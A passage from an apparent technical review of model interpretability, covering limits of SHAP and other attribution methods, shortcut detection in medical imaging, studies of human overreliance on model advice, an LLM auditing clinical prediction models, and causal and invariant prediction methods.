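This attribution is the height of a centered shape function at a single point. Suppose a model uses only income, and an applicant earning $40,000 gets exactly the average prediction. Income's attribution is then zero, whether the curve at $40,000 is rising, falling or flat. Changing the curve above $100,000 would change the average, and therefore the attribution, without changing any prediction near $40,000.

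A user therefore cannot generally tell from the attribution whether a higher income would help, or whether the model responds to income at all. The theorem considers any rule for deciding such a question from attributions alone. Its sensitivity is the probability that it flags a model with the behavior in question, and its specificity is the probability that it clears a model without it, both in the worst case. Then

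$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Flagging models at random does equally well.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the case and that the baseline includes cases outside the range of interest. It also assumes a class of models flexible enough to combine the local behavior with simple bent lines elsewhere. Neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and their attributions do reveal the direction of an effect. The argument about the income curve also applies to additive models, but there the reader is protected by being able to see the whole curve.

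A worst-case theorem doesn't establish whether attributions work for the models people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. They used attributions to infer whether raising a feature would raise the model's output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients, which measure the slope at the case itself, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

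Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the exact question and then querying the model directly. Suppose a developer wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. If the output never changes faster than the feature, the probability of missing such an effect after $n$ random queries is at most $0.6^n$, or about 8% after five queries. For ten features at once, a similar guarantee takes roughly 20,000 queries. Direct querying works on any black box, but it can only test for hazards that somebody has already thought of.

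### Recent tests of faithfulness

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) tested SHAP and LIME by changing features and recording how the predictions moved. It used 16 good models of California house prices and 27 of wine quality. Changing the feature with the highest attribution should move the prediction more than changing the one with the lowest. The test failed 6% of the time for house prices with either method. For wine, it failed 26% of the time with SHAP and 20% with LIME.

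The results for features that the explanations rated as irrelevant matter more for safety. On average, 26% to 33% of the features with attributions near zero still shifted the prediction or the explanation by more than the set tolerance. Spieker and colleagues note that the explanation method may not be at fault, since a feature can matter only in combination with others. Even then, a developer who ignored all the features with near-zero attributions would have missed some that affect the prediction or the explanation.

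The direction of a feature's effect is harder to recover than its importance, as the theorem would suggest. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP values for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of altering those features. The values correlated with the size of the effects at 0.26 to 0.28, but did not correlate reliably with their direction. The weights of a simple linear classifier correlated with the direction at 0.41.

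On some tasks, a developer can avoid these problems by using a readable model. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, compared ten models for identifying people who had had a heart attack, using survey answers from 442,067 Americans. An explainable boosting machine had an AUC within about 0.001 of the best black-box model. With such a model, a developer can calculate each feature's importance exactly instead of estimating it with SHAP or LIME.

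### Finding a flaw that nobody suspects

For images, attribution methods produce a map of the most important pixels. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether such maps expose planted flaws. In one experiment, they pasted a hospital tag onto every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty and trained a network to estimate bone age. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it to other images made the network choose the pre-puberty class more than 85% of the time. For networks that ignored the tag, the figure was below 10%. They ran a similar experiment with photographs of dogs.

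The table shows how closely the maps for tagged images matched an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and unrelated images score close to 0.

| Method | X-rays, network relies on tag | X-rays, network ignores tag | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
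| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the network ignored it as when the network relied on it. For the dog photographs, the gradient map matched the tag better in the network that ignored it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it.

Maps can also miss a real flaw. If a developer does not know about the tag and looks only at images without it, the map cannot highlight it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives an example in which a network learned to recognize sheep by an artificial patch in the training images. The network then often classified sheep without the patch as cows, and the map for those errors highlighted the sheep. Some shortcuts are invisible to people even when present. *Localising Shortcut Learning in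 Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that networks can use such cues to predict a patient's sex from chest X-rays, and proposes comparing many maps statistically instead of inspecting them by eye.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. The median rating for a flawed classifier was 4 without explanations. Explanations lowered it to 3, which is doubtful but not a rejection. It fell to 2 only when people knew about possible flaws and saw scores for named concepts, one of which was the flaw itself. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and argues that some methods may detect unknown flaws, but a hospital should not count on them to do so.

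### Contradictory explanations

Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Of the data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% said they encountered this problem in their daily work. People can also deliberately make LIME and SHAP explanations misleading, as *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) notes.

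Explanations can also change when a lender replaces one model with an equally accurate one from the Rashomon set. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that if features are strongly correlated, no ranking can at once match the model, stay the same after retraining and rank every feature. To see why, suppose two equally good models rank income and debt ratio in opposite orders. A ranking that matches whichever model is in use must change when the lender switches models, and a fixed ranking must be wrong about one of the models. A ranking can avoid both problems only by leaving the two features tied.

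In their lending example, SHAP can rank income as the main factor after about half of 20 retrainings and debt ratio after the rest, so the reason given to a rejected applicant would depend on a random seed. In their survey, 68% of 77 public datasets had unstable rankings. Averaging the attributions of at least 25 models reduced reversals to below 1%, but the average may not describe the model that made the decision. This instability is not SHAP's fault, since models that use different features should have different explanations. Readable models have the same problem when features overlap.

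Advice to applicants can fail for the same reason. A counterfactual explanation tells someone what change would have led to a different decision, such as earning $5,000 more. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, look for advice that works for all the near-optimal models. For a linear score with fitted weights $\hat\theta$, the applicant's new features $x$ must satisfy

$$\hat\theta^\top x - \sqrt{2\varepsilon\, x^\top H^{-1} x} \ge t$$

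Here $t$ is the approval threshold, $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated increase in loss, and $H$ measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights change. The square root is the most that a near-optimal model could lower the applicant's score. The guarantee covers an approximation of the Rashomon set and does not extend to a model trained on very different data.

### How explanations exposed the COVID-19 shortcut

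The strongest case for post hoc explanation comes from research on detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that did this with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such networks in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. As in the earlier work, the positive images came from journal figures and websites, while the negative ones all came from the NIH. The networks could therefore use any difference between the sources to classify the images, instead of signs of the disease. On images from Spain, they lost half of their predictive performance.

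Attribution maps suggested why, as they sometimes highlighted the lungs but also the markers that show left and right, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. To test whether these features mattered, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell to about 1/280 of their former value for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds.

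The swaps provide the proof here, since the maps alone could have been false alarms, but the researchers used the maps to decide which swaps to try. Testing at a new hospital would not have been enough, because some shortcuts work there too. For example, the networks could recognize a patient's sex at both hospitals, and sex could predict the diagnosis at both if more men than women had the disease. Using simpler models would not have solved the problem either, because they lost as much performance on new data as the large networks did.

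Explanations are more useful when features have names. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% test accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting," which came from message headers. Removing many such words lowered test accuracy to 88.6% but raised accuracy on websites about the two subjects from 57.3% to 69.0%. SHAP would probably have revealed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia network by giving asthma a negative attribution. It could also have listed antibiotics among the predictors in Epic's first sepsis model.

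### What a developer may conclude

A developer can test an alarming explanation by changing the suspected feature, comparing the effect with that of similar changes elsewhere, and retraining the model without the feature. If the prediction barely changes, the alarm was probably false. If it changes a lot, the model uses the feature, but the developer still has to decide whether that is dangerous. The asthma pattern, for example, was real, and recognizing its danger took medical knowledge.

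A reassuring explanation justifies much less, because it applies only to the cases that somebody inspected. The model may still use a cue that was absent from those cases, invisible to people, or wrongly scored near zero. Direct tests give better reassurance about specific hazards. If swapping markers on thousands of varied X-rays never changes a prediction much, the developer has good evidence that the network does not depend on markers, but no evidence about the rest of its behavior. With a short readable model, the developer can inspect the entire rule, and the remaining danger is that they will see a flaw without recognizing it.

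## Do people notice the errors that an interpretable model shows?

Whether people recognize a flaw in a model may depend on their task. The experts who caught the asthma pattern were auditing a whole model before anyone used it, and they had time to argue about what it had learned. A doctor on a ward, by contrast, sees one prediction for one patient and has to decide whether to follow it. Many experiments have measured how well people judge single predictions, but hardly any have measured how well they audit whole models.

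*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. If a display just makes people trust the model more, underreliance falls and overreliance rises. Both fall only if people get better at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, but some had a model that used all eight and others had one that used only the number of bathrooms and the square footage. Half of each group saw the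 model's weights, and the other half saw only its predictions. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment, so differences in behavior came from the presentation.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including 252 who worked without a model. After practicing on ten apartments, each person priced twelve new ones. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate.

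The last two apartments were included to test whether people would notice the models' errors. Both models added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so they overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms and an invented one-bedroom apartment with three. In the invented apartment, the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000.

People who could see the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best, so they understood it. But they followed it no more closely on ordinary apartments than other people followed the eight-feature black box. Having any model helped participants, but they would have done even better by copying its predictions.

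People who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment than people who did not. The groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model on the two-bathroom apartment. In an unplanned comparison, people who saw the weights made larger errors in pricing the two-bathroom apartment, and people with no model priced it most accurately.

| Experiment | People recruited | What changed | Did seeing the weights affect how well people corrected the overpricing? |
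|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse for the three-bathroom apartment |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Worse for the three-bathroom apartment |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | No guessing of the model's prediction | Worse for both unusual apartments |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the odd layout | No significant difference |

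The third experiment measured how far people move toward advice. If $u_1$ is a person's first estimate, $m$ the model's prediction and $u_2$ the final estimate, the weight of advice is

$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway toward the prediction, which gives it a weight of 0.5. This measure was about the same for the readable two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. In this experiment, people priced all twelve apartments before they learned that a model existed, and seeing the model's weights no longer made them worse at correcting its errors.

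Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, they showed randomly chosen participants a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message improved estimates whether or not people saw the model's weights, and it essentially eliminated the disadvantage of seeing them.

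These experiments are large and careful, but they cover one linear model, one task and people with no training in pricing apartments. No independent team appears to have repeated them. Still, the experiments refute the assumption that showing people a simple model is enough for them to catch its mistakes. Participants could see the relevant weight, and many understood the model well enough to predict its output.

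### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They diagnosed two patients unaided, with 73.0% accuracy, and six with help from a model. The researchers had deliberately biased the model for three of those six. One biased version gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or older, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

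The study randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to also see a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used, and 231 to see no heatmap. The table gives the change in accuracy from the unaided baseline, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

When the model was biased, the heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 of the 11.3 points that the clinicians had lost (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A moderate benefit is therefore possible, but even the top of that range is well below the full loss.

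A heatmap is a post hoc explanation, and it showed this bias poorly. It highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, so clinicians had to infer that the model was using age. A scoring system would have listed "age 80 or older" with its points. The result is therefore strong evidence against relying on heatmaps to protect patients, but weaker evidence about readable models. Clinicians might still have accepted the age rule, because pneumonia is common in old age.

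### What explanations add on average

Later work has mostly confirmed that explanations add little. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of classification tasks. People with both predictions and explanations outperformed unaided people by 0.52 standard deviations, but outperformed people with only predictions by 0.09. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person with explanations would beat a random person with only predictions about 52.5% of the time. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the advantage was 0.05 and not statistically significant, compared with 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it listed important features, showed similar cases or described what would change the prediction.

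Results from medicine are similar. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* covers 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. A model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

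Even without explanations, people are poor at correcting a model. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new experiments appear, found that people with AI outperform people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations, so human oversight reduced accuracy on average. Oversight could still improve safety if people prevent a few disasters, even when many of their small corrections are unhelpful.

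Researchers have to count correct and incorrect advice separately to see whether people reject the right predictions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, rejecting correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. The paper's other figures imply that the AI was right about 75% of the time, so people rejected roughly 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice. Adding explanations and a breakdown of the advice raised the share of appropriate decisions from 61.8% to 66.9% because people followed the advice more often. They got no better at recognizing when it was wrong.

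Some arithmetic shows why that matters. Suppose advice on yes-or-no decisions is right 75% of the time, and people accept 70% of it without being able to tell good from bad. They decide correctly in 60% of cases:

$$0.75 \times 0.70 + 0.25 \times 0.30 = 0.60$$

If an explanation persuades people to accept 80% of the model's recommendations, they decide correctly in 65% of cases. But they also adopt 20 wrong recommendations per 100 cases, up from 17.5. The explanation would look like a success in an experiment that reported only average accuracy, although people now catch fewer of the model's errors.

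One recent experiment is more favorable to transparent models. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people predicted demand for bikes, and some saw a transparent model displayed as one plot per feature. They tended to make smaller errors than people with a black box, perhaps because they learned from the plots how demand works. Learning this is different from catching a bad prediction, since people can learn from a model's plots and still trust it when it fails.

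Almost all of this evidence comes from written cases and simulations, where a wrong answer hurts nobody. Even *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* studied its 38 intensive care physicians in a physical simulation. Few studies have measured how often clinicians catch a model's errors in routine work.

### Why people miss errors in plain view

The best-supported explanation for the apartment results is that people had too much information. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights did worst at guessing the model's predictions, at following it on ordinary apartments and at pricing them. The researchers noticed this only afterward, but the randomized warning supports the same explanation. Doctors would have far more information to read in clinical use. A doctor who spent ten seconds on each of the 56 terms in the pneumonia model would need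 more than nine minutes per patient.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to check. Time pressure and heavy workloads should have the same effect, because they leave less attention for checking. Simulated cases usually involve less of both than a real shift does.

People can defer heavily to AI suggestions, even wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones, so experience protected them only partly. An error rate of 12 in 40 right after a perfect start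 is artificial, so these figures probably don't carry over to practice.

Other studies also find that AI errors affect novices most. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents chose the right management for 84.0% of breast-imaging cases when the AI's estimate was correct and 67.3% when it was wrong. Residents early in their training accounted for much of the drop. But this deference may not be specific to machines. Participants followed the black-box model just as closely when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues labeled it "Human Expert."

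People also invent reasons for patterns that are wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes earlier research in which participants saw a correct decision with a flawed explanation. Most tried to reconcile the two instead of doubting the AI. This does no harm when the decision is correct, but the flawed explanation is an early sign of a hidden shortcut. Auditors may also explain away such signs. Most of the data scientists who tried GAM Changer accepted the loan model's odd debt curve, though they could not tell from the curve alone whether they were right.

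### Designs that helped

The warning about odd layouts is the best-tested remedy, because the researchers assigned it at random. A hospital could automate it by flagging patients with rare combinations of features, which are the cases that Varshney and Alemzadeh would send to a person. But the warning in the experiment named the exact features that the model mishandled, and a general detector would often be less specific. It would also miss hazards in common cases, such as pneumonia patients who also have asthma.

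Asking for the user's own judgment first is a plausible remedy, but it has less support. Seeing the weights did no harm in the third apartment experiment, but participants in that experiment also skipped guessing the model's prediction, a step that may have anchored people on inflated prices in the earlier experiments. Nobody randomly assigned the order of judgment. Judging first also does not prevent overreliance. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted radiographs before and after seeing an AI's decision and heatmap. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy still fell by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

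Using fewer features made a model easier to predict, but people who saw just two weights also missed the bathroom error. Ease of checking seems to matter more. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) had people solve mazes with an AI whose suggested path sometimes crossed a wall. People relied on wrong answers less when the display made the crossing obvious. However, the groups with the clearest displays had only 15 and 16 people, and few medical errors are as easy to see as a path that crosses a wall.

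Feedback may help people learn when to doubt a model. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzed 74 studies and found the most promising results where people received explanations and learned the true outcomes. The studies it compared differ in other ways too, and the paper calls for direct experiments. Hospitals would also struggle to provide such feedback, because outcomes arrive late and depend on treatment.

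### Auditing a whole model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their trap apartments by reading the model. They saw that it gave bathrooms a large weight and did not use the number of bedrooms, and worked out which apartments it would overprice. Participants overlooked the bathroom weight while pricing apartments, but it was easy to use for someone looking for a failure. This is the strongest reason to separate judging single predictions from auditing a model, because poor results on the first do not show that auditors will fail.

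There is also little evidence that people will find the errors. No published experiment seems to have given domain experts additive models, trees or scoring systems with known flaws and counted how many flaws they found and how many false alarms they raised. The closest studies are small and concern images. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) asked 54 people to identify defective models and found that they relied mainly on the predictions, even when they also had explanations. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science students marked suspicious concepts in six sessions. The pneumonia study and others like it report successes, and nobody knows how many similar audits missed something.

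An experiment provides the missing numbers for an AI auditor, but not for people. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models, including logistic regressions, explainable boosting machines, boosted trees and neural networks, on data from a large stroke trial. They made three flawed copies of each by underpredicting risk in a subgroup, reversing the effect of a known risk factor or adding an abrupt step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then audited all 32 models three times without knowing which were flawed. It could not see inside the models and could only request predictions for patients it made up.

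The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits and listed it first in 68 of those. But of the 1,089 problem reports that a program could check, 60% were wrong by that check. Most of these failures described real but tiny steps in the tree-based models and the boosting machines, and 15% of the checkable reports described something that the program could not find in the model. The auditor listed an average of 22.5 problems per audit for boosting machines, which count as readable, and 1.5 for logistic regressions. It also reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of models with no planted flaw.

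A person reading the same jagged curves would have the same difficulty telling which patterns are real, and how surprising a pattern is would not help much. GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, but only 11% of them held up in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of features.

These results weaken one argument for readable models, because a hospital may not need one to catch flaws if an AI can find nearly every flaw by querying a black box. However, the instructions listed the three kinds of problem to look for, and a simple script written for those kinds found all 24 flaws. Most of the planted flaws were also large. GPT-6 Astra missed only the weakest reversal, of a risk factor that had originally raised the log odds of death by 0.29. The asthma effect in the pneumonia data is even smaller, at about −0.22.

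## What does causal modelling add to prediction?

The danger of relying on a feature often depends on whether the feature influences the outcome, results from it, or merely shares a cause with it. A predictive model does not contain this information, but developers can use causal modelling to write it down and work out which patterns should still hold at another hospital.

### Causal graphs and interventions

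A causal graph has one node per variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no loops. A variable's direct causes are its parents, and its direct effects are its children. Structural equations add the details, giving each variable's value as a function of its parents and some random noise. Take three variables, each measured as a deviation from its average:

$$X \leftarrow \text{noise} \qquad\quad Y \leftarrow X + \text{noise} \qquad\quad Z \leftarrow aY + \text{noise}$$

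The graph is $X \to Y \to Z$, and the noise terms are independent, each with variance 1. $X$ could be the severity of an infection, $Y$ the organ damage a doctor wants to predict, and $Z$ a blood marker that the damaged organ releases. The number $a$ measures how strongly the marker responds to damage. *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues, 2023) explains that structural equations have arrows instead of equals signs because they assign values. Damage produces the marker, so rearranging the last equation does not show that the marker produces damage.

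An intervention sets a variable from outside. It replaces that variable's equation and leaves the others alone. Suppose that $a$ is 1 and a doctor observes $Z = 3$. The expected damage is then 2, because a high reading is evidence of damage. If the doctor instead injects the marker until $Z = 3$, which researchers write as $do(Z=3)$, the expected damage stays at 0. In terms of probabilities, the intervention deletes the term for $Z$:

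$$P(x,y,z) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)\,P(z \mid y) \qquad\quad P(x,y \mid do(Z=z)) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

Two variables can also move together because a third influences both, which is called confounding. Ganguly and colleagues mention that countries where people eat more chocolate have more Nobel prizes per person. Prosperity probably raises both, and getting people to eat more chocolate would not increase the number of prizes.

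The Markov boundary of an outcome is the smallest set of features that, once known, makes all the others useless for predicting it. Under standard assumptions, it consists of the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. These other causes help people interpret the effects. For example, a high reading on a blood marker of damage is weaker evidence of damage if the patient takes a drug that also raises the marker.

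With enough data, a program that minimizes average loss will use the whole boundary, $X$ and $Z$ in the example. *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) defines causal feature selection as the search for this boundary. A product sold as using "causal feature selection" may therefore rely on effects of the outcome as well as its causes, and relying on effects makes a model fragile.

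### Why direct causes give stable predictions

If something disturbs $X$ or $Z$, the equation for $Y$ does not change, so the damage has the same distribution as before among patients with the same $X$. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) states the general principle that an outcome, given all its direct causes, keeps the same distribution under interventions on any variables except the outcome itself. Economists discussed this idea as early as 1944, under the name "autonomy."

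Indirect causes do not generally have this property. Suppose salty food leads to strokes only by raising blood pressure. If a population starts taking blood pressure drugs, salt intake will predict strokes less well, while the relation between blood pressure and strokes stays the same. A model that uses only some of the direct causes can fail too.

The principle leads to a guarantee about the worst case. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the set of all environments that interventions on the features can produce. Then

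$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{parents of } Y] \quad \text{minimizes} \quad \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \; \mathbb{E}_e\left[(Y - f)^2\right]$$

over all predictors $f$. The reason is simple when the noise in $Y$ has a fixed variance. The causal predictor's error equals that variance in every environment. But $\mathcal{E}$ includes environments where someone has set all the other features to constants, and there no predictor can do better than the causal one. So no predictor can have a lower worst-case error.

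*Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) presents this result for linear models. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015), Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues prove a related result that does not require knowing what causes what. They assume only that the outcome has a stable relation to some subset of the features, and show that predicting from that subset is optimal if an adversary chooses the next task.

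The causal guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Every direct cause of the outcome is among the features. A model that guides hospital admission has to predict before treatment begins, so it lacks one of the direct causes of survival. This is why the asthma pattern was dangerous even though asthma really did influence survival, through the care it prompted.
- No unmeasured variable influences both the outcome and its direct causes. Otherwise, the fitted relation mixes the effect of the causes with the effect of the confounder.
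- The mechanism that produces the outcome stays the same. A new treatment can change it, and so can a new definition of the label.
- New settings differ from the old ones only through interventions on the features. If a hospital's records leave out everyone who died on the first day, the relation between causes and outcome can change even though nobody intervened on anything.
- The developer knows the true relation between the causes and the outcome. In practice, they have an estimate, and where there are no training cases the estimate is an extrapolation, whether or not the features are causal.

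The lowest possible worst-case error can still be high. If nobody has measured any strong causes of the outcome, the causal predictor gives everyone nearly the same prediction, and its error is stable but large.

### What the guarantee costs

The blood marker example shows when the guarantee is worth having. Suppose a developer trains on data with $a = 1$. The best predictor from $X$ alone is $X$ itself, and its squared error is 1, the variance of the noise in $Y$. The best predictor from both features is $(X+Z)/2$. If the marker's response changes to some other $a$ and nobody retrains the model, substituting the structural equations gives its error:

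$$\frac{(1-a)^2 + (2-a)^2 + 1}{4}$$

The last column of the table shows the error after refitting the weights for the new value of $a$, which is $1/(1+a^2)$.

| Response $a$ | $X$ alone | $X$ and $Z$, trained at $a=1$ | $X$ and $Z$, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 1.00 | 3.50 | 0.50 |

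At a hospital with a slightly less sensitive test ($a = 0.8$), the model that uses the marker is still much better than the causal predictor, which leaves it out. But it is disastrous at a hospital that records the marker on a reversed scale ($a = -1$). The causal predictor becomes the better choice only when $a$ drops below about 0.38, after the marker has lost more than 60% of its response.

If a developer expects $a$ to be either 0.8 or −1 at the next hospital, the causal predictor has the lower expected error only if the chance of a reversal exceeds about 13%. A cautious developer might compare worst-case errors instead, and the better choice then depends on the range of $a$. If $a$ always stays between 0.5 and 1, the model with both features has the better worst case, with an error of at most 0.88. If $a$ can fall to 0, where the marker carries no information, no predictor can guarantee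 an error below 1, and $X$ alone is the right choice.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, found in simulations that causal features gave the best accuracy only after a strong shift in the data. On the 16 real tasks they tested, using all the features worked better than using only the causal ones.

The refitted column suggests that a hospital with some outcome data of its own could also keep the marker and correct its weight. When the scale is reversed, the marker is as informative as before, and the harm comes entirely from using the old weight.

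### Searching for stable relations in data

Developers rarely know the causal graph, so several methods use data from different environments, such as hospitals or years, and look for relations that hold in all of them. Pooling the data removes the distinctions between environments that these methods need.

Invariant causal prediction, which Peters and colleagues introduced, works in three steps:

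1. For every subset of the features, test whether a regression on that subset has the same weights and the same spread of errors in all environments.
2. Discard the subsets that fail.
3. Report only the features that appear in every remaining subset.

If the tests wrongly reject a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, then with probability at least 95% every reported feature is a direct cause. This is because the tests retain the true set of causes at least 95% of the time, and when they do, any feature common to all retained sets must be in the true set.

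The table shows what happens in the blood marker example with plenty of data from two hospitals.

| Subset | Hospitals differ only in $a$ | Hospitals differ only in average $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| No features | Survives | Fails |
| $X$ | Survives | Survives |
| $Z$ | Fails | Fails |
| $X$ and $Z$ | Fails | Survives |
| Reported causes | None | $X$ |

When the hospitals differ only in how the marker responds, the damage $Y$ has the same distribution at both, so the method cannot reject the empty subset and identifies no causes. It can rule out $Z$ as a cause, but it cannot establish that $X$ is one unless something disturbs $X$.

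With data from a single environment, the method identifies no causes, except through occasional testing errors. A hidden confounder or a change in the outcome's mechanism can make even the true causes fail the test. The basic search also has to test every subset of features, and the 46 features in the pneumonia data have about 70 trillion subsets. Peters and colleagues suggest limiting the size of the subsets or screening the features first.

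The method's caution helps safety by protecting against naming false causes, but the reported list may omit some direct causes, and a stable prediction needs all of them.

Invariant prediction can also be combined with readable models. In *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines*, Godon, Bauvin and colleagues (2023) warn that short rules can fool people, because a readable rule may still rest on a spurious association. Their program builds a list of conditions that must all hold for a positive prediction. Before adding a condition, it tests whether the outcome depends on the environment among the cases that the condition would settle. If so, the program drops the condition. Godon and colleagues prove that this approach can find the direct causes without searching every subset of variables, provided that the outcome follows such a list and the environment does not directly affect the outcome.

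But small samples are more dangerous in Godon and colleagues' method than in Peters and colleagues' original. If Godon and colleagues' test misses a dependence, a spurious rule goes into the model, whereas failing to reject a wrong subset in the original method can only shorten the list of reported causes.

For images, no single pixel is a cause of anything interesting, so choosing among features makes little sense. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, instead train a network to compute new features such that the same final step is optimal in every environment. In the practical version, the network's output $\Phi$ is itself the prediction, and training minimizes

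$$\sum_{e} \left( R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w}\, R_e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2_{w=1} \right)$$

Here $R_e$ is the risk in environment $e$. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes the predictor if multiplying all its predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error in that environment. A predictor that can be improved this way is not optimal there.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant training on handwritten digits that they had colored so that color predicted the label better than shape did. They reversed the correlation between color and label in the test images. A network with ordinary training did worse than chance on these images. The invariant network did better, although it was less accurate on the training data.

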